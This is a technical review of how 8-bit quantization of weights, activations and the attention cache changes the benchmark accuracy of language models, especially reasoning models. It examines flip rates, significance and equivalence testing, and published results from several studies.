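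| Mistral 24B | FP8, dynamic scales | 875 | 853 | 6.83% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Llama 70B | FP8, dynamic scales | 346 | 306 | 3.21% | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| Llama 70B | INT8 W8A8 | 485 | 362 | 4.18% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |

FP8 caused no significant loss in any of these models, and INT8 caused a significant loss only at 70B. This does not show that FP8 is better than INT8 at 70B, because the FP8 result there is also close to the usual 5% threshold. Testing whether FP8 is better would require comparing the two compressed models directly, but Kübler and colleagues compared each only with BF16.

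The p-values above pool all questions, so a loss on one small benchmark can go undetected. Kübler and colleagues therefore added two tests. One looks at the benchmark with the clearest loss and corrects for having picked it, and the other combines the benchmarks' separate p-values using Fisher's method. They flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 5%. They should also flag the 8B model with INT8 weights and 16-bit activations under this rule. Its pooled p-value was 0.21, but both other tests gave about 0.013, largely because it had 17 losses and 4 gains on GPQA. This is probably a false alarm, because the W8A8 version, which also rounds the activations, had 27 losses and 24 gains on the same benchmark, and running three tests at the 5% level can raise false alarms in up to 15% of harmless cases.

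None of the models in the table is a reasoning model. The closest test to long reasoning is MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which the model writes out a solution. When the 8B model ran a second time with the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH. In the three versions with 8-bit weights and activations, 15% to 16% of the MATH answers flipped, with more losses than gains in each version. These versions scored 44.3% to 44.7%, while five BF16 runs scored 44.9% to 45.3%. That could be a real loss of about 0.7 points, offset by gains on the multiple-choice benchmarks. However, a pattern like this can easily appear by chance in one of six benchmarks, and the test that corrects for this did not flag any of the three versions.

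### The flip rate as a measure of damage

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed judging compression by the flip rate and by KL divergence, which measures how much the token probabilities have changed. They argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so tests should measure how much its behaviour has changed. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points under six compression schemes, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits with GPTQ caused hardly any flips. On GSM8K, where problems take several steps to solve, 12% to 30% of answers flipped under the 8-bit and 4-bit versions from one software library.

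Models quantized to 8 bits gain nearly as many right answers as they lose, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the two most likely options. In Llama-2-70B, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. On a four-option test, LLM.int8() changed 3.0% of this model's right answers and 7.2% of its wrong ones.

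For a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, those rates mean 18 losses and 29 changed wrong answers. If a third of the 29 become correct by chance, there are about 10 gains. Dutta and colleagues report that the actual share is usually higher than a third, which brings gains closer to losses. The explanation doesn't require the two to be equal, though, so a small net loss can remain.

To show that flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 two-part conversation tasks on a ten-point scale. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 in 16 bits and 7.06 with LLM.int8(), but Llama-2-13B rose from 6.52 to 6.86 with SmoothQuant. They attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, which could also explain some of the losses. They also acknowledge that flips are "only a warning" and may not lead to visible harm.

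Kübler and colleagues reply that flips occur without quantization. Repeating the run, changing the hardware or using different inference software flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers in the 8B model. Dutta and colleagues had described 5% flips as significant. A tester who used that figure as a cutoff would reject the FP8 version of the 8B model, which flipped 8.7% of answers without losing accuracy, and accept the INT8 version of the 70B model, which flipped only 4.2% but got worse.

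Kübler and colleagues have the better argument about whether a model has become worse. But their figures also support part of Dutta and colleagues' case. The 8-bit versions of the 8B model flipped about three times as many answers as the 16-bit reruns, so 8-bit rounding changed the model's behaviour more than a change of hardware did, even though the changes cancelled out in the score. That matters to a company that needs the same answers as before, for example because it has already checked them.

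Later work also treats the two questions separately. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that equal accuracy does not guarantee the same result on each test item. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average share of probability that had moved, with a median ratio of 1.05. This makes it easy to predict how often the most likely token will change, but Felicio notes that a copy's closeness to the original does not always match its accuracy on tasks.

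### What small benchmarks can detect

The formula for the standard error also shows how many questions a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of δ at the 5% level, the number of questions must be about

N = f · (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

The first number in the bracket sets the 5% threshold, and the second sets the 80% chance, called the power of the test. With 10% flips and a loss of 1 point, N is 0.10 × 6.18 / 0.0001, or about 6,200 questions. Detecting a loss of half a point takes four times as many.

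The benchmarks that researchers use for reasoning models are much smaller. The table applies the same 10% flip rate to each of them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error, points | Loss detectable with 80% power, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | 120 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 268 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
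| All five together | 2,405 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

On AIME-120, a 10% flip rate means 12 flips. The result would be significant only if at least 10 of them were losses, a net fall of at least 6.7 points. On a single year of AIME, which has 30 problems, the same rate means three flips. Even if all three were losses, the p-value would be 0.125, so no loss could be significant. The figures for GSM8K and MATH-500 are somewhat pessimistic for strong models, which have fewer flips because they get nearly everything right.

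Questions that never flip contribute nothing to the test, so researchers can save time by dropping them. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on a version of MMLU-Pro with written answers and removed the questions on which its result never changed. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86% of the flips that a 4-bit version produced. The trimmed benchmark detects a loss of accuracy nearly as well as the full one, but it doesn't give a normal accuracy score.

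### Repeated runs

A flip rate of 10% is optimistic for a reasoning model with random sampling. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks. The two runs had different outcomes on 9 tasks, a flip rate of 22.5%. If a model's chances of solving different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs will have different outcomes on a third of the questions. At that rate, the number of questions needed to detect a 1-point loss rises to about 20,600.

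Greedy decoding is a poor way to reduce run-to-run variation. Miller warns that it changes the behaviour under study and can make scores vary more from question to question. In reasoning models, it also doesn't remove the run-to-run variation caused by 16-bit arithmetic.

A better method is to run each version several times and average the results for each question. Miller's formulas give the variance of the difference between two versions as

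(τ² + 2σ²/K) / N

K is the number of runs per question, σ² is the average variance of a single run's result, and τ² measures how much the effect of quantization differs between questions. If question difficulty is evenly spread, σ² is 1/6. If quantization also affects every question equally (τ = 0), the standard error of the difference in accuracy on AIME-120 falls from 5.3 points with one run per question to 1.3 with 16 and 0.7 with 64. Detecting a 1-point loss with 80% power would then take about 172 runs per question for each version.

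More runs do not reduce τ, the standard deviation across questions of the change in the model's chance of success. If τ is 10 points, the standard error on 120 questions stays above 0.9 points however many times the models run. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that for single runs, random variation in the answers is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this random variation, which can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

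Repeated runs of the same question should not be counted as new questions. Kübler and colleagues give the extreme case where every repeat produces exactly the same answers. Each repeat then adds the same losses and gains, so the p-value shrinks towards zero even though the repeats add no information. They avoid this with a permutation test, which takes the difference between the two versions' average scores on each question, reverses the sign of a random selection of these differences, and recalculates the mean. After many rounds, the p-value is roughly the share of rounds in which the recalculated mean was at least as large as the actual one.

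Kübler and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20B, with 24 runs for each of 228 questions from AIME and GPQA. Limiting the model's text to 32,000 tokens, instead of 128,000, lowered its score by 7.0 points, which the test detected with p = 0.00001. A rerun of the unmodified model scored 0.47 points higher than the first run. The experiment shows that the method works for a reasoning model, but it did not test 8-bit weights or activations. OpenAI already releases most of this model's weights in a 4-bit format, so the only 8-bit change they tested was to the cache.

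Testing many versions of a model makes it more likely that at least one will appear different by chance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared coding agents compressed with AWQ and GPTQ, not with an 8-bit format, on 115 problems with three runs each. One of the eight comparisons had a p-value of 0.027. Even if compression has no effect, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. After correcting for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was significant.

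### Why finding no loss does not establish equivalence

If an 8-bit model and its original score the same on AIME-120, with 12 flips, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to +4.7 points. A test with so few questions would usually miss a loss of 3 points, so finding no loss is weak evidence that there is none.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes the standard procedure for testing whether two models are equivalent. Before the experiment, researchers declare a margin, which is the largest difference they would accept, such as 2 points. They call the models equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

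By this standard, a model can be significantly worse than its original and still equivalent to it. For the 70B Llama model in INT8, the interval for the loss runs from 0.37 to 0.84 points, which excludes zero but lies within a 1-point margin. For the FP8 version, it runs from about zero to 0.40, which lies within even a half-point margin. Whether a loss of 0.6 points is acceptable depends on the application and on how much the user saves.

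Singh also calculates how many questions such a test needs, using flip rates from published results for compressed models. At a margin of 2 points, the typical figures are 749 for GPQA, 1,184 for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU, another multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPQA needs the fewest, although its questions are harder, because its answers flipped least. These figures use 0.842 in the power formula, which is correct for showing that a model is no more than 2 points worse. A two-sided test, which shows that the difference is within 2 points in either direction, requires 1.282 instead and about 39% more questions. GSM8K would then need around 1,640 questions, but it has only 1,319.

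Public results rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 309 comparisons from Red Hat's releases of Llama-3.1 models in INT8, FP8 and a 4-bit format. Of these, 17% established equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference (about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level), and nearly 78% showed neither. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin declared in advance or the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. Singh does not say the claims are false, and 10 of the 11 with enough information to assess were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin by his formula.

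*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) calls a quantized model "task-lossless" if its accuracy stays within the range that the original covers from run to run. This is a sensible minimum, but it gets easier to meet as the benchmark gets smaller and noisier, so it cannot replace a fixed margin. The paper's stricter standard requires the two models' token probabilities to overlap by at least 99% on average. Even if a quantized model met that standard, its long chains of thought would almost always diverge from the original's.

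*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares FP8 and BF16 versions of a reasoning model on 32 benchmarks. FP8 scored higher on 17 and lower on 15, and averaged 0.06 points higher. Only three differences exceeded 2 points, all on benchmarks with at most 541 questions. This makes a large general loss unlikely, but the average leaves out IFBench, an instruction-following test. On IFBench, 11.7% of the FP8 model's responses were empty, compared with 10.3% for BF16, partly because the model had not finished its reasoning. Excluding IFBench makes the accuracy comparison cleaner, but it also removes a kind of failure that quantization might make more common.

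## Benchmark accuracy at 8 bits

Liu and colleagues published the most complete set of 8-bit results for reasoning models. They quantized QwQ-32B and six DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All their 8-bit versions use 8-bit integers for weights, activations and the KV cache (W8A8KV8). They made each version with SmoothQuant, QuaRot or FlatQuant and tested it on the five benchmarks described earlier, with random sampling and up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

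The table gives each model's average accuracy over the five benchmarks in BF16, and the change in percentage points under each 8-bit method.

| Model | BF16 | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.72 | −4.43 | +0.96 | −0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.30 | −1.30 | – | +0.88 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.88 | +1.03 | −0.23 | −1.28 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.49 | −1.57 | +0.64 | +0.05 |
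| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.70 | −0.56 | +0.81 | −0.08 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.08 | −0.13 | −0.63 | +0.36 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.02 | +0.49 | +1.21 | +0.18 |

Of the 20 quantized versions, ten scored higher than the original model and ten scored lower. The average change is −0.20 points, or +0.02 without SmoothQuant on the 1.5B model. QuaRot has no result for the 7B model because that model's layer sizes don't fit the Hadamard transform.

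### The best of three methods

Liu and colleagues call a version "lossless" if its average falls by no more than 1 point, "fair" if it falls by 1 to 3, and "risky" if it falls by 3 or more. By that rule, 16 of the 20 versions are lossless, three are fair and one is risky. They conclude that 8-bit quantization is lossless for every model, but they count only the best method for each.

The reported scores are the same ones used to pick the best method, and each comes from a single attempt per question, so luck partly determines which method wins. If 8-bit rounding had no effect, the best of three 8-bit versions would still beat the original three times out of four. In the table, the best version beats the original for all seven models, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

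The size of the gains also fits this explanation. Excluding the 1.5B model, the standard deviation between the methods' averages for the same model is typically about 0.9 points. With that much variation, the best-scoring of three equally good versions would score about 0.8 points above its true level on average. The best versions in the table beat their originals by an average of 0.84 points. The same effect could hide a real loss of 0.8 points, so "lossless" is too strong for a version chosen this way.

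The results still look good without the selection. The 17 versions of the six larger models show an average change of −0.01 points, with a standard error of about 0.45, so an average loss of more than about 0.75 points is unlikely. The standard error for any one version is about 1.3 points, which is too large for a fair result to be clear evidence of harm or for a small gain to be evidence that there was none.

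When a method must be chosen in advance, the relevant figure is its average change in accuracy across models. This is −0.04 points for FlatQuant, which Liu and colleagues recommend, and −0.92 for SmoothQuant, or −0.34 without the 1.5B model. Several of these researchers also developed FlatQuant, but they do not claim a clear advantage for it at 8 bits, and QuaRot's average is higher.

Liu and colleagues also write that the best method loses less than 1 point on all tasks, which is true of the averages but not of every benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, even the best 8-bit version of R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 2 points below the original. The difference is four questions out of 198, so it may well be due to chance.

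### Hard tasks and reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell more on harder tasks at 3 and 4 bits. The table compares the average change in accuracy across all methods at 8 bits with the change under FlatQuant at 4 bits. Both columns cover the six models with 7B or more parameters.

| Benchmark | W8A8KV8, all methods | W4A4KV4, FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | +0.6 | −9.0 |
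| LiveCodeBench | +0.4 | −6.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| MATH-500 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| GSM8K | −0.1 | −0.9 |

AIME-120 loses ten times as much accuracy as GSM8K at 4 bits, but it has the largest gain at 8 bits. GPQA-Diamond has the largest loss at 8 bits, but a single GPQA score can vary by nearly 3 points from run to run, and all three versions of each model are compared with the same BF16 run. More than 90% of the GPQA loss comes from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose BF16 run may have scored high by chance.

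Liu and colleagues also report that models trained with reinforcement learning lose more accuracy when quantized than distilled ones do. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME-120, compared with 10 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. There is no sign of this at 8 bits, where all three quantized versions of QwQ scored higher on average than the original, though each solved one fewer AIME problem. The pattern does not hold consistently at 4 bits either. Under FlatQuant (W4A4KV4), QwQ lost 0.84 points and the distilled model lost 2.33. The comparison includes only one 32B model of each kind, so the difference may come from something other than the training method.

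### The smallest model

SmoothQuant's 4.43-point loss relative to BF16 on the 1.5B model is too large to be just chance, but its size depended on the calibration text. Liu and colleagues measured it with their default, text from the Pile, a general-purpose collection. The loss fell to 2.61 points with Wikipedia text and to 1.75 with mathematical reasoning text.

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs*, repeated part of this work on Huawei's Ascend processors, an alternative to Nvidia's chips. They used the same five benchmarks, the same sampling settings and an 8-bit cache again. The changes below are recalculated from their benchmark scores.

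| Model | BF16 | SmoothQuant | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.9 | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.1 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.8 | +2.1 | −0.2 |

The recalculation matters most for QwQ-32B. Luo and colleagues print a BF16 average of 81.29, but the five scores behind it average 77.76. Their table therefore lists a loss of 1.38 points for a quantized version that gained 2.1, and a loss of 3.7 points for another that lost 0.2.

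The 1.5B model again did worst. Under SmoothQuant, its correct answers fell from 32 to 16 on AIME-120 and from 431 to 377 on MATH-500, and the MATH-500 drop is far larger than chance would explain. The model lost more accuracy on these two tests than on GSM8K, as it did at lower bit widths, so harder tests may again suffer more when 8-bit rounding substantially lowers accuracy. Under FlatQuant, however, it lost slightly more on GSM8K than on the two harder tests.

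FlatQuant lowered this model's score by 5.2 points on Ascend but by only 0.41 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Nearly half of that gap comes from the baselines, since the BF16 model happened to score 2.2 points higher on Ascend. Luo and colleagues describe their Ascend results as consistently worse than those on GPUs and blame the chip's operators. But their SmoothQuant version of QwQ-32B scored 79.91, above the 78.50 in the earlier study. They also only simulated the quantization, rounding the numbers and then calculating in higher precision, so errors in the chip's 8-bit arithmetic cannot explain the difference.

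Differences in calibration are a more likely cause. At 4 bits (W4A4KV4), Luo and colleagues found that FlatQuant calibration became unstable, and their 14B model averaged 32.13%, compared with 67.43% for Liu and colleagues. Luo and colleagues call 8-bit quantization a reliable choice for Ascend. That seems fair for their larger models, but both 8-bit versions of the 1.5B model fall into their "risky" category.

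Two studies of Huawei's small openPangu models offer weaker evidence. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding only the weights to 8 bits was effectively lossless for models with 1 and 7 billion weights across 18 tasks. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) also rounded the activations and tested the models on two programming benchmarks in three reasoning modes. INT8 kept over 90% of the 16-bit accuracy, so a score of 80 could fall to almost 72.

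### FP8 and INT8 on the same model

The results above all use integer formats. In 2024, Kurtić and colleagues compared FP8 and INT8 on Meta's Llama-3.1 chat models, which are not reasoning models. After more than 500,000 evaluations, they described FP8 as essentially lossless and reported an average accuracy loss of 1 to 3% per task for INT8.

They tuned their quantization settings on an older group of benchmarks and then tested them on a harder group. This keeps choosing the settings separate from testing them, which picking the best of three methods does not do. The table gives the changes in points for both groups and for the second group's hardest competition problems (MATH Level 5).

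| Llama-3.1 model | Older group, FP8 | Older group, INT8 | Harder group, FP8 | Harder group, INT8 | MATH Level 5, FP8 | MATH Level 5, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 70B | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.2 | +1.9 | −2.2 |
| 405B | +0.1 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −3.1 |

INT8 looks about as accurate as FP8 on the older benchmarks, but on the harder ones it loses 1.2 points at 70B and 0.8 at 405B, or 2.7% and 1.7% of the original scores. The INT8 settings may have fitted the older benchmarks too closely, or difficult questions may be more sensitive to INT8 rounding. The MATH Level 5 results favour the second explanation for large models, although the swings in FP8 scores show that results from a single benchmark are noisy.

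INT8 results also depend on how carefully engineers convert the model. Kurtić and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which the 405B model lost 10 points in INT8 compared with FP8. Using their own settings, Kurtić and colleagues measured a loss of 0.7 points. A poor INT8 result may therefore reflect the conversion settings more than the format.

Four of the same researchers then tested reasoning models in Red Hat's *Deployment-ready reasoning with quantized DeepSeek-R1 models* (March 2025), which compared both formats on the six R1 distilled models that Liu and colleagues used. Each model answered every question in AIME 2024 (30 problems), MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond 20 times. Red Hat reports that FP8 matched BF16 and that INT8 kept about 99% of the original accuracy. The exception was again the 1.5B model, which kept 97% in INT8.

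Twenty attempts per question remove much of the luck that affects single runs. If the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, the standard error of the change in one model's average score is about 0.9 points, so a 1% loss in one model is too small to detect. The 1.5B model averages around 50, so its 3% loss is about 1.5 points, which could also be chance. That loss is more convincing alongside the two SmoothQuant results for the same model, because three research groups found the largest INT8 loss in the smallest model they tested.

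FP8's advantage over INT8 in large models has less independent support than it seems, because all three comparisons depend on Red Hat's recipes. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon found an INT8 loss in a 70B Llama model, but they tested a version made by Red Hat. The company has a commercial interest in promoting its compressed models. Amazon's test at least shows that outside researchers could detect the loss.

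### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent reasoning models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts hold most of the weights, so quantizing them saves the most memory. An error in the router could send a token to the wrong expert, so engineers usually keep the router at higher precision.

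*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the October 2026 report with 32 paired benchmarks, describes a model of this kind from the Indian company Gnani.AI. The model has 31.75 billion weights and uses 3.31 billion of them for each token. Gnani.AI converted only the experts to FP8, with one fixed scale per tensor, and left the attention layers, router and output layer in BF16. The experts hold about 94% of the weights, so the model still shrank from 63.5 to 32 GB.

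Scores on individual benchmarks changed by up to 3.6 points, although the average change was near zero. The table shows the benchmarks that require the most demanding reasoning, along with the instruction-following test IFEval, which had the largest loss. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Benchmark | BF16 | FP8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 74.38 | 75.00 | +0.62 |
| AIME 2026 | 74.58 | 77.29 | +2.71 |
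| HMMT February | 60.83 | 64.38 | +3.55 |
| HMMT November | 63.33 | 63.54 | +0.21 |
| Beyond-AIME | 53.56 | 53.37 | −0.19 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65.03 | 65.66 | +0.63 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 57.74 | 57.93 | +0.19 |
| IFEval | 82.81 | 79.30 | −3.51 |

Accuracy did not fall with FP8 on the hardest mathematics tests, but the gains are not evidence that FP8 helps. The AIME and HMMT scores are consistent with 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference between the FP8 and baseline scores.

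The fall on IFEval is 19 of 541 prompts. If 10 to 15% of results flipped at random between the two versions, the probability of a fall that large would be about 0.5 to 2% on a single benchmark, but about 15 to 40% on at least one of 32. Three related tests in Indian languages changed by less than 1 point each, so a general loss of instruction-following is unlikely.

The rise in empty responses on IFBench, which Gnani.AI left out of the average, is about four responses if the test had its usual 300 or so prompts. The prompts that the two versions left unanswered only partly overlapped, so chance seems to play a large role in which ones fail. Four extra failures are therefore weak evidence that quantization harmed the model.

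Nvidia used a similar mixture of formats for a larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The experts and the Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state, are in FP8. The attention projections stay in BF16 and the router in FP32. The cache is in FP8 in both the quantized version and the "BF16 baseline", so comparing them would not measure the effect of an 8-bit cache. A good result for an "FP8 model" of this kind is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rounding every layer, as Liu and colleagues did with INT8.

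Some models are 8-bit to begin with. DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8, which the Ascend 910C chip does not support. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how Huawei converted R1 to INT8 with SmoothQuant and GPTQ. The natural baseline for the INT8 version is the FP8 model, because a comparison with BF16 would not isolate the effect of the conversion.

Practical limits also affect which models get tested. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that FP8 would not run for a mixture-of-experts model because the experts' dimensions did not divide evenly into FP8 blocks in the configurations that fit into memory. On the same software, an FP8 version of Qwen3-14B, a dense model, scored 0.38 points higher than its 16-bit original on GSM8K. The author treats this difference of five questions out of 1,319 as noise.

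Some developers now release 4-bit versions of their models instead of 8-bit ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists BF16 and 4-bit versions for release, but no FP8 version. Nvidia reports that the 4-bit version of its 120-billion-weight model kept a median of 99.62% of BF16 accuracy over 36 benchmarks, with extra training to adapt it to the rounding. A median can hide large losses on a few benchmarks, and this result does not carry over to ordinary post-training quantization. Still, the result makes it less plausible that similar models would unavoidably lose much accuracy at 8 bits.

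### Agentic tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or a Python interpreter. A changed token can lead it to choose a different tool, which affects every later step. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested agents for the company Kamiwaza AI. The benchmark, KAMI, has 19 task templates involving files, text, spreadsheets and databases. Roig filled each template with 30 sets of random values and ran most models eight times, for 4,560 attempts each.

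The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the same type of AMD chip.

| Model | Original | FP8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 88.2 | 88.8 | +0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.6 | 73.1 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.6 | 74.5 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6 | 63.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7 | 60.0 | +1.3 |

Roig calls the improvements in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B significant because the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions do not overlap. Those intervals reflect only the variation between runs. All the attempts come from the same 19 templates, so if rounding changes how a model approaches one template, the results of its 240 attempts can shift together. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about office tasks in general than results from 4,560 independent tasks would be.

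Such shifts can be large. In one text-search task, the model had to find the words at two random positions in a file, which models do reliably only by writing code. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 57.9% of attempts in its original format and 40.0% in FP8. When either version used Python, the code worked about 98% of the time, but the FP8 version used it in only 41% of attempts, compared with 59% for the original. On a database task, the FP8 version did better, scoring 71.7%, compared with 56.2% and 58.8% in two tests of the original. Despite these differences, the overall score changed by only 0.6 points.

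The software and hardware also complicate the comparison. Roig did not use the same version of the inference software for every model. The unquantized Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% on AMD's chip and 59.7% on Intel's, a gap almost as large as the apparent gain from FP8. However, Roig mostly tested FP8 versions released by the models' own developers, so Kamiwaza had less reason than those developers to want them to do well.

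All five FP8 versions ran without a long chain of thought. In the original format, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 58.7% to 69.1% and its average output from 449 to 4,930 tokens per task. Roig did not test an FP8 version with reasoning on, when the agent generates about eleven times as many tokens and there are more points at which rounding can change what it does.

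## Storing the attention cache in FP8

Every token that a reasoning model writes adds to its key-value cache. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values with 128 numbers in each:

64 × (8 + 8) × 128 = 131,072 numbers per token

| Text in the cache | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of 500 tokens | 0.13 GB | 0.07 GB |
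| One chain of thought of 30,000 tokens | 7.9 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Eight chains of 30,000 tokens | 63 GB | 31 GB |

*SplitZip* (Guo and Joshi, 2026) gives a matching figure of 8 GiB for a 32K-token cache in 16 bits. The model's weights take up about 64 GB in BF16, so the caches for eight chains of that length use as much memory as the weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits saves 32 GB once, while rounding the cache saves another 3.9 GB for every user whose chain has reached 30,000 tokens.

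Long chains also gain the most speed. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, April 2026) reports measurements of the speedup in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. For Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H100, FP8 cut the time each cached token adds to a generation step to 54% of the BF16 figure. FP8 also adds a small fixed delay, so it was faster only above about 7,000 tokens.

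### Rounding keys, values and attention

For each new token, attention compares a vector called the query, q, with every key k in the cache. It then uses the results as weights to average the values v:

w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

output = Σ_i w_i v_i

Here d is the number of entries in a key, 128 in Qwen3-32B. Because the scores are exponentiated, an error of 0.1 in one token's score changes its weight by about 10% relative to the others. Errors in the values partly cancel when the values are averaged. Keys are also harder to round. In a 2-bit test of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, *MixKVQ* (2025) found much larger errors in a few channels of the keys than in the rest, while errors in the values were more even.

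According to vLLM's documentation page *Quantized KV Cache*, the simplest option uses one scale for all of a layer's keys and one for all its values. By default both scales are 1.0, so the software rounds each number to the nearest E4M3 value without rescaling it. E4M3's relative precision is about the same for any number between 0.016 and 448, so numbers in that range lose little precision by not being rescaled. The page recommends calculating the scales from sample texts instead. Some kernels also allow separate scales for each attention head.

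Storing the cache in FP8 is different from computing attention in FP8. Software can store the keys and values in 8 bits and convert them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so only the keys and values lose precision. FP8 attention also rounds the queries and the weights w_i, and multiplies in 8 bits. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, vLLM's FP8 cache setting also turns on FP8 attention.

One severe failure of FP8 attention came mainly from how Hopper chips add numbers, rather than from the cache format. The chips lose precision when they add up a very long series of FP8 products, and in the last step of attention the series is as long as the text. On a test of finding a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues measured 91% accuracy in BF16 and 13% in FP8. Regularly moving the partial sums into a true 32-bit register raised FP8 accuracy to 89%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do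 not have this flaw.

### A small loss in two Llama models

In the earlier statistical study by Kübler and colleagues at Amazon, FP8 caused a significant loss only when it was used for the cache and attention, with the weights left in BF16. The table compares this setup with FP8 weights and activations (with dynamic scales), using the same paired McNemar test.

| Model | Losses, FP8 cache | Gains, FP8 cache | Net loss, FP8 cache | p | Net loss, FP8 weights and activations | p |
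|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.00002 | 0.05 points | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 | 0.20 points | 0.063 |

In the 8B model, the FP8 cache caused a larger loss than FP8 weights and activations did, by about three standard errors. In the 70B model, the two losses are too close to rank, even though only one is significant at the 5% level. The evidence for that loss is also weaker, because it was not significant in one of the study's three tests.

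Half of the 8B model's net loss came from the written solutions in MATH, where its score fell from 45.2% to 43.2%. A software bug forced the researchers to run the FP8 test on one GPU instead of eight. The BF16 model scored 44.9% on one GPU, so a fairer estimate of the loss is 1.7 points. Most of the rest came from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, where the model writes no reasoning, so some of the harm must arise while it reads the prompt. Writing adds more changes, since 15.5% of MMLU-Pro answers flipped when the model wrote them out, compared with 7.2% when it only chose an option.

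The only reasoning model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, lost 0.16 points with an FP8 cache (p = 0.39). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this test would usually fail to detect a loss as large as the 8B Llama's.

### SplitZip's five comparisons

Some companies process prompts on one machine and generate answers on another, so they have to send the cache over a network. Guo and Joshi developed a lossless way to compress it for the transfer. To show why users might prefer lossless compression to FP8, they rounded the prompt's part of the cache to E4M3 and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell in all five comparisons. LongBench-v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The last column gives the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

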